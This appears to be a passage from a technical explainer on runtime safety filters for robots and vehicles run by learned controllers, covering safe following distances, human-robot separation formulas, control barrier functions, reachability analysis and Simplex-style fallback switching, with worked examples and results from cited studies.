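d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

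Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car, and a negative result counts as zero. The formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough because the leader brakes harder than the follower. After their speeds become equal, the leader is slower than the follower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

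Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the response time is 0.5 seconds. The follower may accelerate at 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the leader brakes at up to 8 m/s². During the response time the follower covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 m to stop, while the leader stops in 25 m, so the minimum gap is about 43 m.

The required distance depends strongly on the braking values. If the follower always brakes at 6 m/s² or more, 24 m is enough. But if the leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a follower with the original braking value needs 48 m and could hit the leader if it kept only 43 m. If the follower assumes no limit on the leader's braking, it has to keep 68 m away, as if the leader could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the follower cannot know how well the leader's brakes work, and argue that regulators should set the braking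 values.

When the gap becomes too small, the follower must start braking at a_min,brake or harder within the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. A car that always does this provably never hits the car in front, as long as the leader does not brake harder than assumed or drive backwards. A car with several neighbours calculates an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest, so computation grows only linearly with the number of neighbours.

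If two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, the model adds their stopping distances to get the minimum safe gap. With the values above, and braking of 6 m/s² for the car going the wrong way, that gap is about 117 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later presented formal safety theorems for both cases, assuming that a car stops before it changes between forward and reverse.

### Robots near people

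Industrial robots use a similar calculation, called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must stay far enough from people to stop before it can touch them. The minimum distance is

S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The first term is the distance a person moving at speed v_h can cover towards the robot during the robot's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s. The next two are the distances the robot covers while reacting and while braking. C allows for how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

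*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives example values for a UR5, a common industrial arm. The person moves at 0.8 m/s and the robot at 0.3 m/s, the reaction and stopping times are 0.08 and 0.15 seconds, C is 8 cm, and the two error margins are 2 cm each. If the robot brakes evenly, the minimum distance is about 0.35 m, and the person's movement accounts for more than half of it. ISO 13855, a standard that engineers use to position light curtains, sets higher fixed approach speeds of 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for reaching. At 1.6 m/s, the minimum distance for the UR5 rises to 0.53 m.

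These formulas first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that supplemented the main safety standard for industrial robots, and are now part of the standard itself. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026), ISO 10218-2:2025 covers the method in section 5.14.5 and gives the formulas in Annex L. That annex is normative, so an installation that uses the method must follow it to comply with the standard. But the companion part, ISO 10218-1:2025, excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots that interact with the public.

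Solving the distance formula for the robot's speed gives a speed limit that changes with the measured distance S. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives a limit of this kind from the same quantities, with all the margins combined in C:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

If a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 5 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.1 m, the robot may move at up to 1.34 m/s when the person is 1 m away and up to 0.51 m/s when the person is 0.5 m away. At 0.26 m or less, it must stand still.

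Factory installations often use a simpler rule. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows down in proportion to the distance when someone is in the warning field, and stops when someone enters the protective field. If engineers set the two boundaries at 0.26 m and 1 m in the example above, the robot may move at 0.43 m/s when the person is 0.5 m away. This is safe here, but slower than the formula allows.

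Both rules need an upper bound on the stopping time, which is easier to find for an arm bolted to the floor than for a walking robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing controller and on where it is in its stride. The paper therefore uses the worst measured stopping time and does not claim a certified distance. A humanoid can also walk towards the light curtain, and its speed then adds to the person's.

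Assuming that a person always approaches at a fixed speed can slow a robot unnecessarily. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead assumes that the person's acceleration is constant and predicts the smallest distance between the person and the robot while the robot brakes. The margin C must then also cover the difference between the person's assumed and actual motion.

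### Policies that output several actions at once

Many recent robot policies output a sequence of future actions, called a chunk. They include diffusion policies, networks that refine random noise step by step into motions like those in human demonstrations. Chunks make the motion more consistent and give a large network time to compute its next output. But while the robot carries out a chunk, the policy does not react to anything new. The policy in Agarwal's system outputs ten actions at a time and the robot executes 20 per second, so each chunk lasts half a second, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s covers a metre.

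Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a target can be geometrically suitable when the policy chooses it but outdated by the time the robot acts on it. Robots therefore need a rule for when to replace an earlier action sequence based on new observations. A collision check that runs only when a chunk of actions arrives has the same weakness, and Wilkinson and colleagues argue for checking individual actions instead.

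Agarwal measured how often the hazard's position needs updating, in simulations where the hazard moved at only 50 mm/s. When the software updated the position at least once a second, the robot disturbed the hazard in 23% to 25% of episodes. With an update every four seconds, the rate was 30%, no better than with no updates. Updating more than once a second brought no clear benefit, but a person's hand moves much faster than this hazard.

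Checking a whole chunk in advance is still useful for choosing between alternatives. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that generates 8 or 16 candidate chunks and uses a learned model to rank them by predicted progress and risk. A geometric check then removes every candidate that breaks a hard constraint, whatever its rank. The robot executes only the beginning of the best remaining chunk before it chooses again. If none remains, the robot tries to stop safely, then to back out the way it came, then to plan again with more candidates, and finally asks a person to take over.

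In simulation, adding the ranking raised task success by 7 percentage points over the geometric check alone. But the learned model still missed 14% of collisions, so the team was right to use only the geometric check to determine which motions are allowed. All three authors work for a robotics company, and they have not yet tested the system on a physical robot.

### Slowing down along the planned path

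When a check rejects a motion, the robot needs a safe alternative. Some filters push the arm away from the obstacle, for example with control barrier functions. This can make a policy trained on demonstrations less reliable, because it puts the arm in positions that never occurred in training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) introduces path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which changes only the arm's speed along the path the policy chose.

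The software first turns the actions it will use from a chunk into waypoints and computes the fastest smooth trajectory through them that respects the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Then, up to 1,000 times per second, it takes the next short piece of the trajectory, adds a stop along the same path, and checks the combined motion against the worst-case regions of all moving objects. If the motion is clear, the robot executes the short piece. Otherwise it executes the stop from the last successful check, so it always has a verified stop available.

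The team also left speed out of the policy's inputs. The policy receives only camera images and joint angles, so a slow or stationary arm does not produce unfamiliar inputs.

The team tested the method in simulation on three robot-arm tasks: lifting a block, putting a can in the right place and fitting a square nut onto a peg. During each task, a ball moved across the tabletop. The table gives the share of 100 attempts in which the robot completed the task. In the last two rows, the robot had to be stationary whenever contact was possible.

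| Control method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no safety filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS trajectory, safety filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Path-consistent filter, one action at a time | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| PACS with whole chunks | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |

Braking barely changed the success rate, which was 70% without it and 69% with it. The original controller achieved 91%, so most of the loss came from a different part of the method. Römer and colleagues attribute that loss to small inaccuracies in converting the policy's hand movements into joint angles.

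This loss disappeared on a physical Franka FR3, a seven-joint research arm, where the policies already output joint movements. The tasks included sorting blocks next to a person, taking a block from a moving hand, and feeding. Most of the feeding tests used a printed face. Sorting allowed no contact, while the other two tasks allowed contact below an energy limit. Over 30 attempts per setting, average success was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. Without the filter, the arm violated its safety constraint 56% of the time. That figure includes every moment at which the arm was moving too fast to rule out a harmful collision, whether or not it hit anyone.

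In the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts with PACS and 43% with the barrier-function filter. The recorded paths support the team's explanation: the barrier-function filter often pushed the arm into areas the demonstrations had not covered, and the policy struggled to recover. Each check took 0.2 milliseconds with PACS and 0.64 milliseconds with the barrier-function filter.

Slowing down works when the obstacle moves away. If a box stands in the planned path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there until the policy proposes a different path. Römer and colleagues designed the method for moving objects and leave fixed obstacles to future work on replanning.

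### Hardware tests with vision-language-action models

Two 2026 projects tested filters on physical robots controlled by π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. In both, the filter could move the arm off its path. Wilkinson and colleagues trained the model further on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl. Without the filter, the Franka FR3 robot completed the task on a cluttered table but hit several objects. With the filter, it completed the task without touching them. In a longer run, it placed the banana twice while avoiding a person and a ball that repeatedly got in its way.

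These demonstrations have no trial count, so they show that the system can run fast enough on a real robot but not how often it fails. Each second, the policy ran 10 times, the software updated the obstacle field 40 times and the filter corrected commands 150 times. The team notes that the method fails if an obstacle moves fast enough, either because the map lags behind the obstacle or because the arm cannot move away in time.

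The team tested the filter in simulation. Over 1,600 episodes with fixed obstacles, it raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% and task success from 49.1% to 55.5%. Pushing the arm off its path therefore does not always lower a learned policy's success rate, because a detour around a fixed obstacle is often necessary and avoiding a collision can save the task. But in tasks that varied the target object, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching.

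Agarwal counted contacts on hardware, using a small SO-101 arm and four placement tasks. A person carried a bottle or a box across the arm's path while the software tracked the object with a camera. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. The difference in contacts is large for such a small test, but the person could not move the object exactly the same way each time, and Agarwal reports no significance test for these counts.

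The filter should cover more than the gripper. In the simulations with fixed hazards, protecting the wrist and forearm as well reduced collisions from 31.3% to 25.2% of episodes. The remaining collisions have several possible causes. The elbow and upper arm are unprotected, the filter only approximates how each part of the arm will move, and the software executes the policy's original command if the filter finds no command that satisfies all its constraints.

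## Changing an unsafe command as little as possible

When a collision check rejects a command, a safety filter can use optimisation to replace it. The filter considers the commands that the actuators can carry out and that keep the machine in a set of states it never has to leave, and picks the one closest to the original command. The barrier-function filter that Römer and colleagues tested on robot arms works this way.

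### Invariant sets and barrier functions

A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some available command keeps the machine inside. If the set also lies within the safe set, a machine that starts in it can avoid violations forever, and the filter only has to keep it from leaving. The largest such set, called the viability kernel, contains every recoverable state. A filter can also use a smaller set, but if it is too small, the machine can't do useful work. Hsu and colleagues give the example of the set of all collision-free standstill positions, which is valid but never lets the robot move.

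Engineers describe the set with a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The machine cannot leave if h never falls at the boundary, so that dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. A computer cannot use this rule directly, because the boundary is infinitely thin and a controller that updates ten times a second would usually step straight over it. The filter therefore applies a condition everywhere in the set:

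dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive and has units of 1/s. h may fall quickly far inside the set, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the machine nears the boundary. Under this condition, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. If the actuators can satisfy the condition from every state in the set, h is a control barrier function.

### The quadratic program

The motion of many machines fits the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state x changes without a command and g describes the effect of the command u. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·f + ∇h·g u, where the gradient ∇h lists how strongly h depends on each state variable. At any given moment everything in this expression except u is a known number, so the filter has to solve:

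minimise ‖u − u_req‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

Finding the safe command closest to the requested command, u_req, is a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems quickly. If u_req already meets the constraints, it is the solution and passes unchanged. Each additional safety requirement adds one inequality.

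With two or more actuators, the closest safe command may steer as well as brake. Suppose a rover's controller requests an acceleration of 1 forwards and 0 sideways, and an obstacle ahead and to one side imposes the constraint 0.8u_x + 0.6u_y ≤ 0.2. Braking alone would cut the forward acceleration to 0.25. The quadratic program gives (0.52, −0.36), which keeps about half the forward acceleration and swerves away from the obstacle. Engineers can weight the distance, for example to penalize swerving more than braking.

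The guarantee depends on including the actuator bounds. *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Fawn and Scheutz, 2025) omits them from its filter for a learned policy that moves a simulated robot arm across a table. The filter uses a function V that is 1 at obstacles and 0 at the goal, and in each free grid cell equals the average of the neighbouring values. It changes the arm's velocity only as much as needed to make V fall at a rate of at least kV, where k is a constant. Where V is nearly flat, this can require a very high speed. With V = 0.9, a slope of 0.1 per metre and k = 1/s, the arm would have to move at at least 9 m/s. The safety proof therefore holds only if the arm can reach whatever speed the formula gives.

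### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is at distance d from a wall, approaches it at speed v and can brake at up to a. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), so the room left over after a full stop is

h = d − v²/(2a)

If u is the acceleration towards the wall, then d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate u, which gives dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the barrier condition and solving for u gives

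u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Now take d = 5 m, v = 2 m/s and a = 1 m/s², so that h = 5 − 2 = 3 m. A learned controller requests an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² towards the wall. A plain cap of ±1 m/s² passes this request at any distance. The filter's output depends on α:

| α (1/s) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Command sent (m/s²) | Distance at which braking from a steady 2 m/s must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
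| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6 m |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 m |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 m |
| 10 | 14 | 0.8 | 2.2 m |

With α = 1 the filter reduces the request to 0.5, and with α = 0.5 it replaces the request with gentle braking. Setting u = 0 in the inequality gives the last column. The vehicle needs 2 m to stop from this speed, so a large α delays the intervention until almost the last moment, while a small α makes it earlier and gentler.

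At h = 0 the inequality becomes u ≤ −a, which requires full braking for any value of α. The inequality never requires harder braking than that, because h/v cannot be negative while the vehicle approaches the wall from inside the set. The quadratic program therefore always has a solution in this example.

The proof assumes that the filter updates continuously. For a real control loop with steps of length Δt, Hsu and colleagues require α to be less than 1/Δt, since otherwise h could fall below zero in one step. The car from the first section was 10 m from the wall at 12 m/s and could brake at 8 m/s², so h = 1 m. With ten steps per second, the limit on α is 10. At that limit, the formula gives the same gentle braking of 1.3 m/s² as before, which uses up nearly all the remaining room in one step. With α = 1 it gives 7.3 m/s², almost full braking. Even a smaller α leaves a slight error. If the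 vehicle in the table accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, h falls to 2.70 m, although the continuous condition would keep it above 2.71 m. Designers need a small margin to cover this error.

If h were only the distance d, dh/dt would be −v, which does not contain the command, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The stopping-distance formula avoids this by including the speed. Another common remedy is to add a multiple of the distance's rate of change, which gives h = d − cv for some constant c.

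The remedy fails for some machines in particular states. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan) gives the example of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that must stay on one side of a vertical plane. Its rotors push it sideways only when it is tilted, so changing the thrust while it hovers level has no immediate sideways effect.

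### Where valid sets come from

Finding a set that is invariant under the machine's actuator limits is much harder than solving the quadratic program, and engineers have four main ways to do it.

For simple machines they can derive the set by hand, as with the wall. Hobbs and colleagues also derive one for a freely rotating spacecraft. Without torque its rotational energy stays constant, so all states below a chosen energy form an invariant set, and applying no torque is always an acceptable command. Evaluating the formula takes almost no computation, and the proof covers all future time as long as the model is right. However, the set may be smaller than necessary. If the spacecraft's moments of inertia are 12, 12 and 5 kg m², an energy cap that limits rotation about the third axis to 1 rad/s also limits rotation about each of the other two to 0.65 rad/s. For machines whose equations are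 polynomials, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for a set automatically, but Hobbs and colleagues describe the computation required as moderate to high.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible set, up to numerical error. The software divides the state space into a grid and gives each state x a value V(x), which starts as the current safety margin g(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It then repeatedly applies the update

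V(x) ← min{ g(x), max_u min_w V(next state) }

where the next state follows from x, the command u and a disturbance w. Each update looks one step further ahead and assumes the best command against the worst disturbance. When the values stop changing, V(x) is the smallest margin that the machine will ever have if it acts as well as possible, and the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest invariant set. For the vehicle and the wall, without disturbances, V is exactly d − v²/(2a).

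The grid causes the limit of about six state variables mentioned in the first section. With 100 grid values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. The filter only looks up precomputed values while the machine runs, but a new obstacle or a change in the machine requires recomputing them. The simplest filter built on V leaves commands alone until the machine reaches the boundary and then overrides them completely, which can make the machine jerk back and forth. If V is smooth, engineers can use it as the barrier function in the quadratic program instead.

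A third approach, the backup barrier function, simulates a known backup manoeuvre at each control step, as an implicit monitor does. For the vehicle at 5 m and 2 m/s, simulated full braking ends 3 m from the wall, which gives the value of h without a formula. The filter must also account for how the present command affects this distance. At 2.1 m/s, the vehicle would stop about 0.2 m closer to the wall. The software calculates such sensitivities along the whole simulated path and turns them into one linear constraint for each sampled point and one for the end of the path.

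The filter only has to keep the backup manoeuvre available, not execute it. Keeping it available also ensures that the quadratic program has a solution, because the backup command satisfies the constraints. The guarantee covers all future time if the manoeuvre respects the actuator limits and ends in an invariant set, and if the constraints are tight enough to cover the path between sampled points. The drawback is that the filter has to run a simulation at every step.

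Llanes and colleagues extend the method to handle disturbances by computing a box that contains every state the machine could reach under the backup controller. A single simulation of a system with twice as many variables gives the box's lower and upper corners. The filter requires the whole box to fit inside the manoeuvre's final invariant set at some time within the simulated horizon. For two quadrotors moving in a vertical plane, with eight state variables in total, computing the box took less than 5 milliseconds and solving the optimisation took less than 1 millisecond, so the filter could run 100 times per second on a small onboard computer. In the flight experiment, an unsafe controller sent both aircraft to the same position, and the filter kept them apart.

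*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) applies similar boxes to a spacecraft test platform that must keep pointing within a permitted cone. Its filter takes about 1 millisecond in a loop that runs ten times per second, but it switches to the backup command instead of computing the closest safe one.

The fourth option is to learn the function from data, which works for machines with too many variables for a grid. Hsu and colleagues describe methods that fit a barrier function to expert demonstrations or to states labelled safe or unsafe. A trained network is quick to evaluate but may assign a positive value to a state the machine cannot recover from. Some methods add a proof based on how fast the function can change between the sampled states. Others give a probability of safety, if the training and deployment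 environments come from the same distribution.

A safer use of learning is to train only the backup manoeuvre and check each proposal by simulation. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the backup controller then does not need to be proven safe, because the machine can always follow the last path that passed the check, as with PACS.

### When no command satisfies every constraint

A quadratic program with no solution is called infeasible. This can happen when h is chosen without accounting for actuator limits. Suppose an engineer uses h = d − cv for the vehicle, with c = 1 s. At 4 m from the wall and 4 m/s, h is zero, so the vehicle is still on the edge of the supposedly invariant set. The barrier condition now requires braking at 4 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², so the vehicle needs 8 m to stop. The set is therefore not invariant, and the filter's quadratic program becomes infeasible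 only when a crash is already unavoidable.

Constraints that are each valid alone can also conflict. With α = 0.5, the wall in the worked example requires an acceleration of −0.25 m/s² or less. If a truck is close behind and the machine must accelerate at 0.1 m/s² or more to avoid being hit, no command satisfies both constraints. To rule this out, engineers must find a single invariant set for all the constraints, which is harder than finding one for each. A disturbance or a wrong braking estimate can also take the machine out of a valid set, after which even full braking may not satisfy the condition.

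A common remedy is a slack variable, which lets the filter violate a constraint but penalises the violation. The filter minimises (u − u_req)² + ps², where s is the amount by which the command exceeds the safety limit and p is a penalty weight. The actuator bounds stay fixed because they are physical limits. In the conflict above, an engineer could keep the wall constraint strict and add slack to the other. The filter would then brake at 0.25 m/s² and miss the second requirement by 0.35 m/s².

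Slack guarantees a solution but weakens the safety guarantee, sometimes even when there is no conflict. With the wall's limit of −0.25 and the request of 0.8, a penalty weight of 10 gives a command of −0.15, because breaking the limit slightly is penalized less than moving all the way to it. A weight of 1,000 gives −0.249. Slack therefore suits requirements such as comfort or a preferred speed better than the distance to a person.

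The software also needs a rule for when the strict program fails. Llanes and colleagues send the backup command. Agarwal's robot-arm filter executed the original request, which is much worse because that request is by then known to break at least one constraint.

### Testing several manoeuvres in parallel

A filter that simulates only braking is of little use on ice, even if a lane change would still avoid the obstacle. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) therefore simulate a library of manoeuvres at every control step. They call these fallback policies and use the term "backup policy" only for a manoeuvre proven to end in an invariant set.

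For each manoeuvre, the software finds the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and discards the manoeuvre if that margin is not positive. It turns each remaining manoeuvre into a barrier constraint and calculates the size of the range of commands that the constraint allows within the actuator bounds. It then selects the manoeuvre with the largest range and solves one quadratic program for the command closest to the request. If no manoeuvre passes, the machine executes the one with the largest margin, without a safety guarantee. The library also includes the original controller, so a safe plan can pass even when all the emergency manoeuvres would be more restrictive.

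The selection rule can change a command more than necessary, even though the filter is supposed to change commands as little as possible. Suppose the request is 0.8, one manoeuvre permits commands from −1 to 0.5 and another permits only 0.7 to 1. The second permits the request unchanged, but Kim and colleagues select the first and send 0.5. They compared this rule with a version that uses the same library but selects whichever manoeuvre requires the smallest change, an older filter that uses several backup manoeuvres, and four filters that each use a single manoeuvre. The table gives failures over 100 trials per simulation, counting collisions, cases in which the filter found no acceptable command, and timeouts where the test had a time limit.

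| Simulation | Largest range of commands | Smallest change | Older multiple-backup filter | Best single-manoeuvre filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in hospital corridors | 14% | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Car on black ice | 0% | 34% | 0% | 14% |
| Quadrotor in a warehouse, simplified physics | 0% | 82% | 85% | 68% |
| Quadrotor among moving spheres, full physics | 0% | 16% | 84% | 1% |

In the hospital simulation, stretchers that fill the width of the corridor approach at 3 m/s, while the robot can reach only 2.85 m/s. It can't avoid them by stopping or outrunning them, so it has to wait in a side room. The single-manoeuvre filters could only retrace the robot's route, so their failures provide little evidence about filters with a better manoeuvre. The comparison with the smallest-change version is more informative because both had the same manoeuvres available. Kim and colleagues explain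 that selecting the smallest change tends to keep the robot on its route until it no longer has enough time or space to escape. Choosing the closest safe command now can therefore lead to a much larger correction later.

The older multiple-backup filter also selects the smallest change, yet it had no failures on the ice. However, it took 494 milliseconds per step, which is too slow for a moving car, while the new method took 5.9. In the last simulation, the best single-manoeuvre filter failed only once in 100 trials and needed a quarter of the computing time, so the larger library brought little benefit there. Zero failures in 100 trials would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

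In the warehouse, the filter failed less often with a larger library: in 8% of trials with four flight directions, 5% with 16 and none with 64. Average computing time rose only from 13.5 to 23.4 milliseconds, because the simulations are independent and can run in parallel. Kim and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees the library contains a safe manoeuvre. If the safety margin is a distance and some safe path stays at least 0.5 m from every obstacle, it is enough for one path in the library to stay less than 0.5 m from that safe path throughout. Narrower gaps therefore require a denser library to meet this condition.

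The safety guarantee is weaker than that of a proven backup manoeuvre. A simulated path that stays clear for three seconds may lead to a collision in the fourth, and passing the test now does not ensure that any manoeuvre will pass at the next step. Kim and colleagues prove lasting safety only for libraries of certified backup manoeuvres with valid barrier functions, and only while the machine's dynamics and the constraints stay the same. There was no such guarantee in the hospital, where the failure rate was 14% (12% collisions or infeasible steps and 2% timeouts).

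The team also ran the filter on two physical machines. A small wheeled rover drove between the corners of a 4 by 3 m area for three minutes while three people walked through it. The filter compared 50 manoeuvres over a horizon of three seconds, and cameras in the room measured everyone's position. A quadrotor made two flights to 11 waypoints each, among simulated moving obstacles, with 10 in one flight and 12 in the other. Its onboard computer took about 32 milliseconds per step on average to test 20 manoeuvres, within the 50 milliseconds allowed by the rate of 20 commands per second. Kim and colleagues do not report the longest computing time, which matters more than the average because the filter must finish before every command. The trials also had no unfiltered runs for comparison, and neither machine had to detect obstacles with its own sensors.

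## Switching to a conventional fallback controller

A filter that corrects commands needs a barrier function and an optimisation at every control step. The cruder Simplex architecture executes either the learned controller's command, unchanged, or that of a separately verified fallback controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this arrangement as suited to real-time systems with limited computing power. Switching can also reduce the modelling work. In the framework of *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), the learned behaviour runs unchanged until a single switch to recovery, and only the recovery needs an accurate model.

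### The Simplex rule

A decision module chooses between the two controllers. At every control step, it does the following:

1. Predict the state that the learned controller's command would produce after one control period.
2. Simulate the fallback controller from that state for up to N steps.
3. Accept the command if every state on the predicted path is in the safe set and the path reaches a state in which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely.
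4. Otherwise, execute the fallback controller's command.

With an explicit monitor, a formula replaces the simulation of the fallback.

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, applies the rule to a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, can brake at 1.6 m/s² and chooses a command ten times a second. Its fallback controller brakes as hard as possible and must stop the rover at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, plus a centimetre to allow for gaps between the distance sensors. The rover needs 0.2 m to stop from top speed, so at that speed it can recover only with at least 0.41 m of clearance.

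For example, this rover may be 0.5 m from an obstacle and driving straight at it at top speed, while the network commands it to keep going. One more step would leave 0.42 m, so the module accepts the command. The next step would leave 0.34 m, so the module rejects the command and the fallback brakes. The rover stops 0.22 m from the obstacle.

The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts in a state from which the fallback can recover, and any command the module accepts leads to another such state. When the module rejects a command, the machine is therefore still in a recoverable state, and the fallback can follow the path the module has already simulated.

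### Model predictive shielding and predictive safety filters

In reinforcement learning, this kind of protective component is usually called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses the simulation version of the rule and divides the fallback into two policies. A recovery policy drives the robot towards a state where it can rest safely, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. For a running robot, the recovery policy slows it to a stop and the equilibrium policy keeps it standing. The shield hands control back to the learned controller before the robot has stopped if it can.

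The recovery policy can be a neural network, like the learned backup manoeuvres in the previous section, but the equilibrium policy has to meet a stricter standard. In one of Bastani's examples, a cart balances an upright pole that the slightest disturbance would topple if the cart did nothing. He therefore uses a linear feedback rule and computes a region around the balance point in which the rule provably keeps the pole up. The simulation has to end in that region.

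Computing time grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps. If the simulation runs out of time, the shield can reject the command, which is always safe. The guarantee assumes the robot's dynamics are known and free of random disturbances. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), that extension samples possible outcomes and guarantees recovery only with a certain probability.

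A predictive safety filter searches for a recovery instead of simulating a fixed one. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_req‖² over the commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), with every xₖ in the safe set, every uₖ within the actuator bounds, and x_N in a set where a known controller can keep the machine safe.

Here u_req is the learned controller's request, f is the model of the machine and x₀ is its current state. The machine executes only u₀, and the remaining commands show that a way back exists. If the solver finds no plan at the next step, the machine can follow the rest of the previous plan. Like the filters in the previous section, this one can change a command slightly instead of rejecting it.

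Bastani describes a closely related method, model predictive safety certification, which only accepts or rejects the learned controller's command. It accepts the command if the optimiser finds a plan from the state that the command would produce. Otherwise, the machine follows a plan from its current state.

Searching helps when the best escape depends on the situation, for example when a car can avoid a stalled truck only by changing lanes. But a search is harder to compute than a simulation, and Bastani notes that this is why earlier work on safety certification concentrated on linear systems.

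Some methods combine the two ideas. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a planner that searches for the highest-reward way back to safety, so that interventions reduce task performance less. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the main controller must propose a sequence of future commands that leads back to a safe region. The system simulates the sequence and stores it if it works. When the controller fails to supply a working sequence, the system executes the stored one and then leaves the fallback in control permanently.

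### When to switch

The rule switches to the fallback controller at the last control step from which that controller can still recover, so there is no room for error unless designers add a buffer.

The decision module also has to run often enough to react to danger in time. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) separates this requirement from a second one that engineers must also prove, that the fallback brings the machine back to an acceptable level of risk within a bounded time. At top speed, the rover travels 8 cm between decisions. If the module ran only twice a second, the rover would travel 40 cm between decisions, and the module would have to begin braking up to 32 cm earlier.

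A fixed threshold on one measured quantity, like InnoCube's limit of 20 degrees per second, is simpler. But a threshold that is safe in the worst case causes unnecessary interventions in easier ones. The rover needs about 0.49 m of clearance to continue at top speed for one more step. At 0.1 m/s it needs only about 0.22 m, so a fixed threshold of 0.49 m would stop it in many places where it could safely continue.

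### When to switch back

In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stayed disabled after a bad command until somebody re-enabled it. The simplest alternative is to return control to the learned controller as soon as its command passes the check. This can cause chatter, in which control switches rapidly back and forth because the learned controller steers towards the same danger again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make a ride unpleasant for passengers.

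Hysteresis prevents this by setting a stricter condition for the network to regain control than to keep it. On Phan and colleagues' rover, the fallback takes over when clearance at top speed would fall below 0.41 m, but the network gets control back only at 0.81 m. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps, so a second switch cannot follow immediately. A stationary rover in front of an obstacle would never reach 0.81 m, so after braking, the fallback turns the rover to a random safe heading and drives it until it has enough room.

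The team's other method simulates the learned controller for a fixed number of steps and returns control to it only if no new switch would occur. The simulation uses the network's actual behaviour, while the distance condition is based on the worst case. The choice of method affects performance but not safety, because the decision module still checks every command after the learned controller regains control.

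The rover experiment also shows how much time a fallback can take up. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs from random starting points. It ran for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 seconds per affected run, which is slightly longer than the average run of 14 seconds when the team tested the network alone. The fallback searches randomly for open space, which is safe but makes little progress towards the target.

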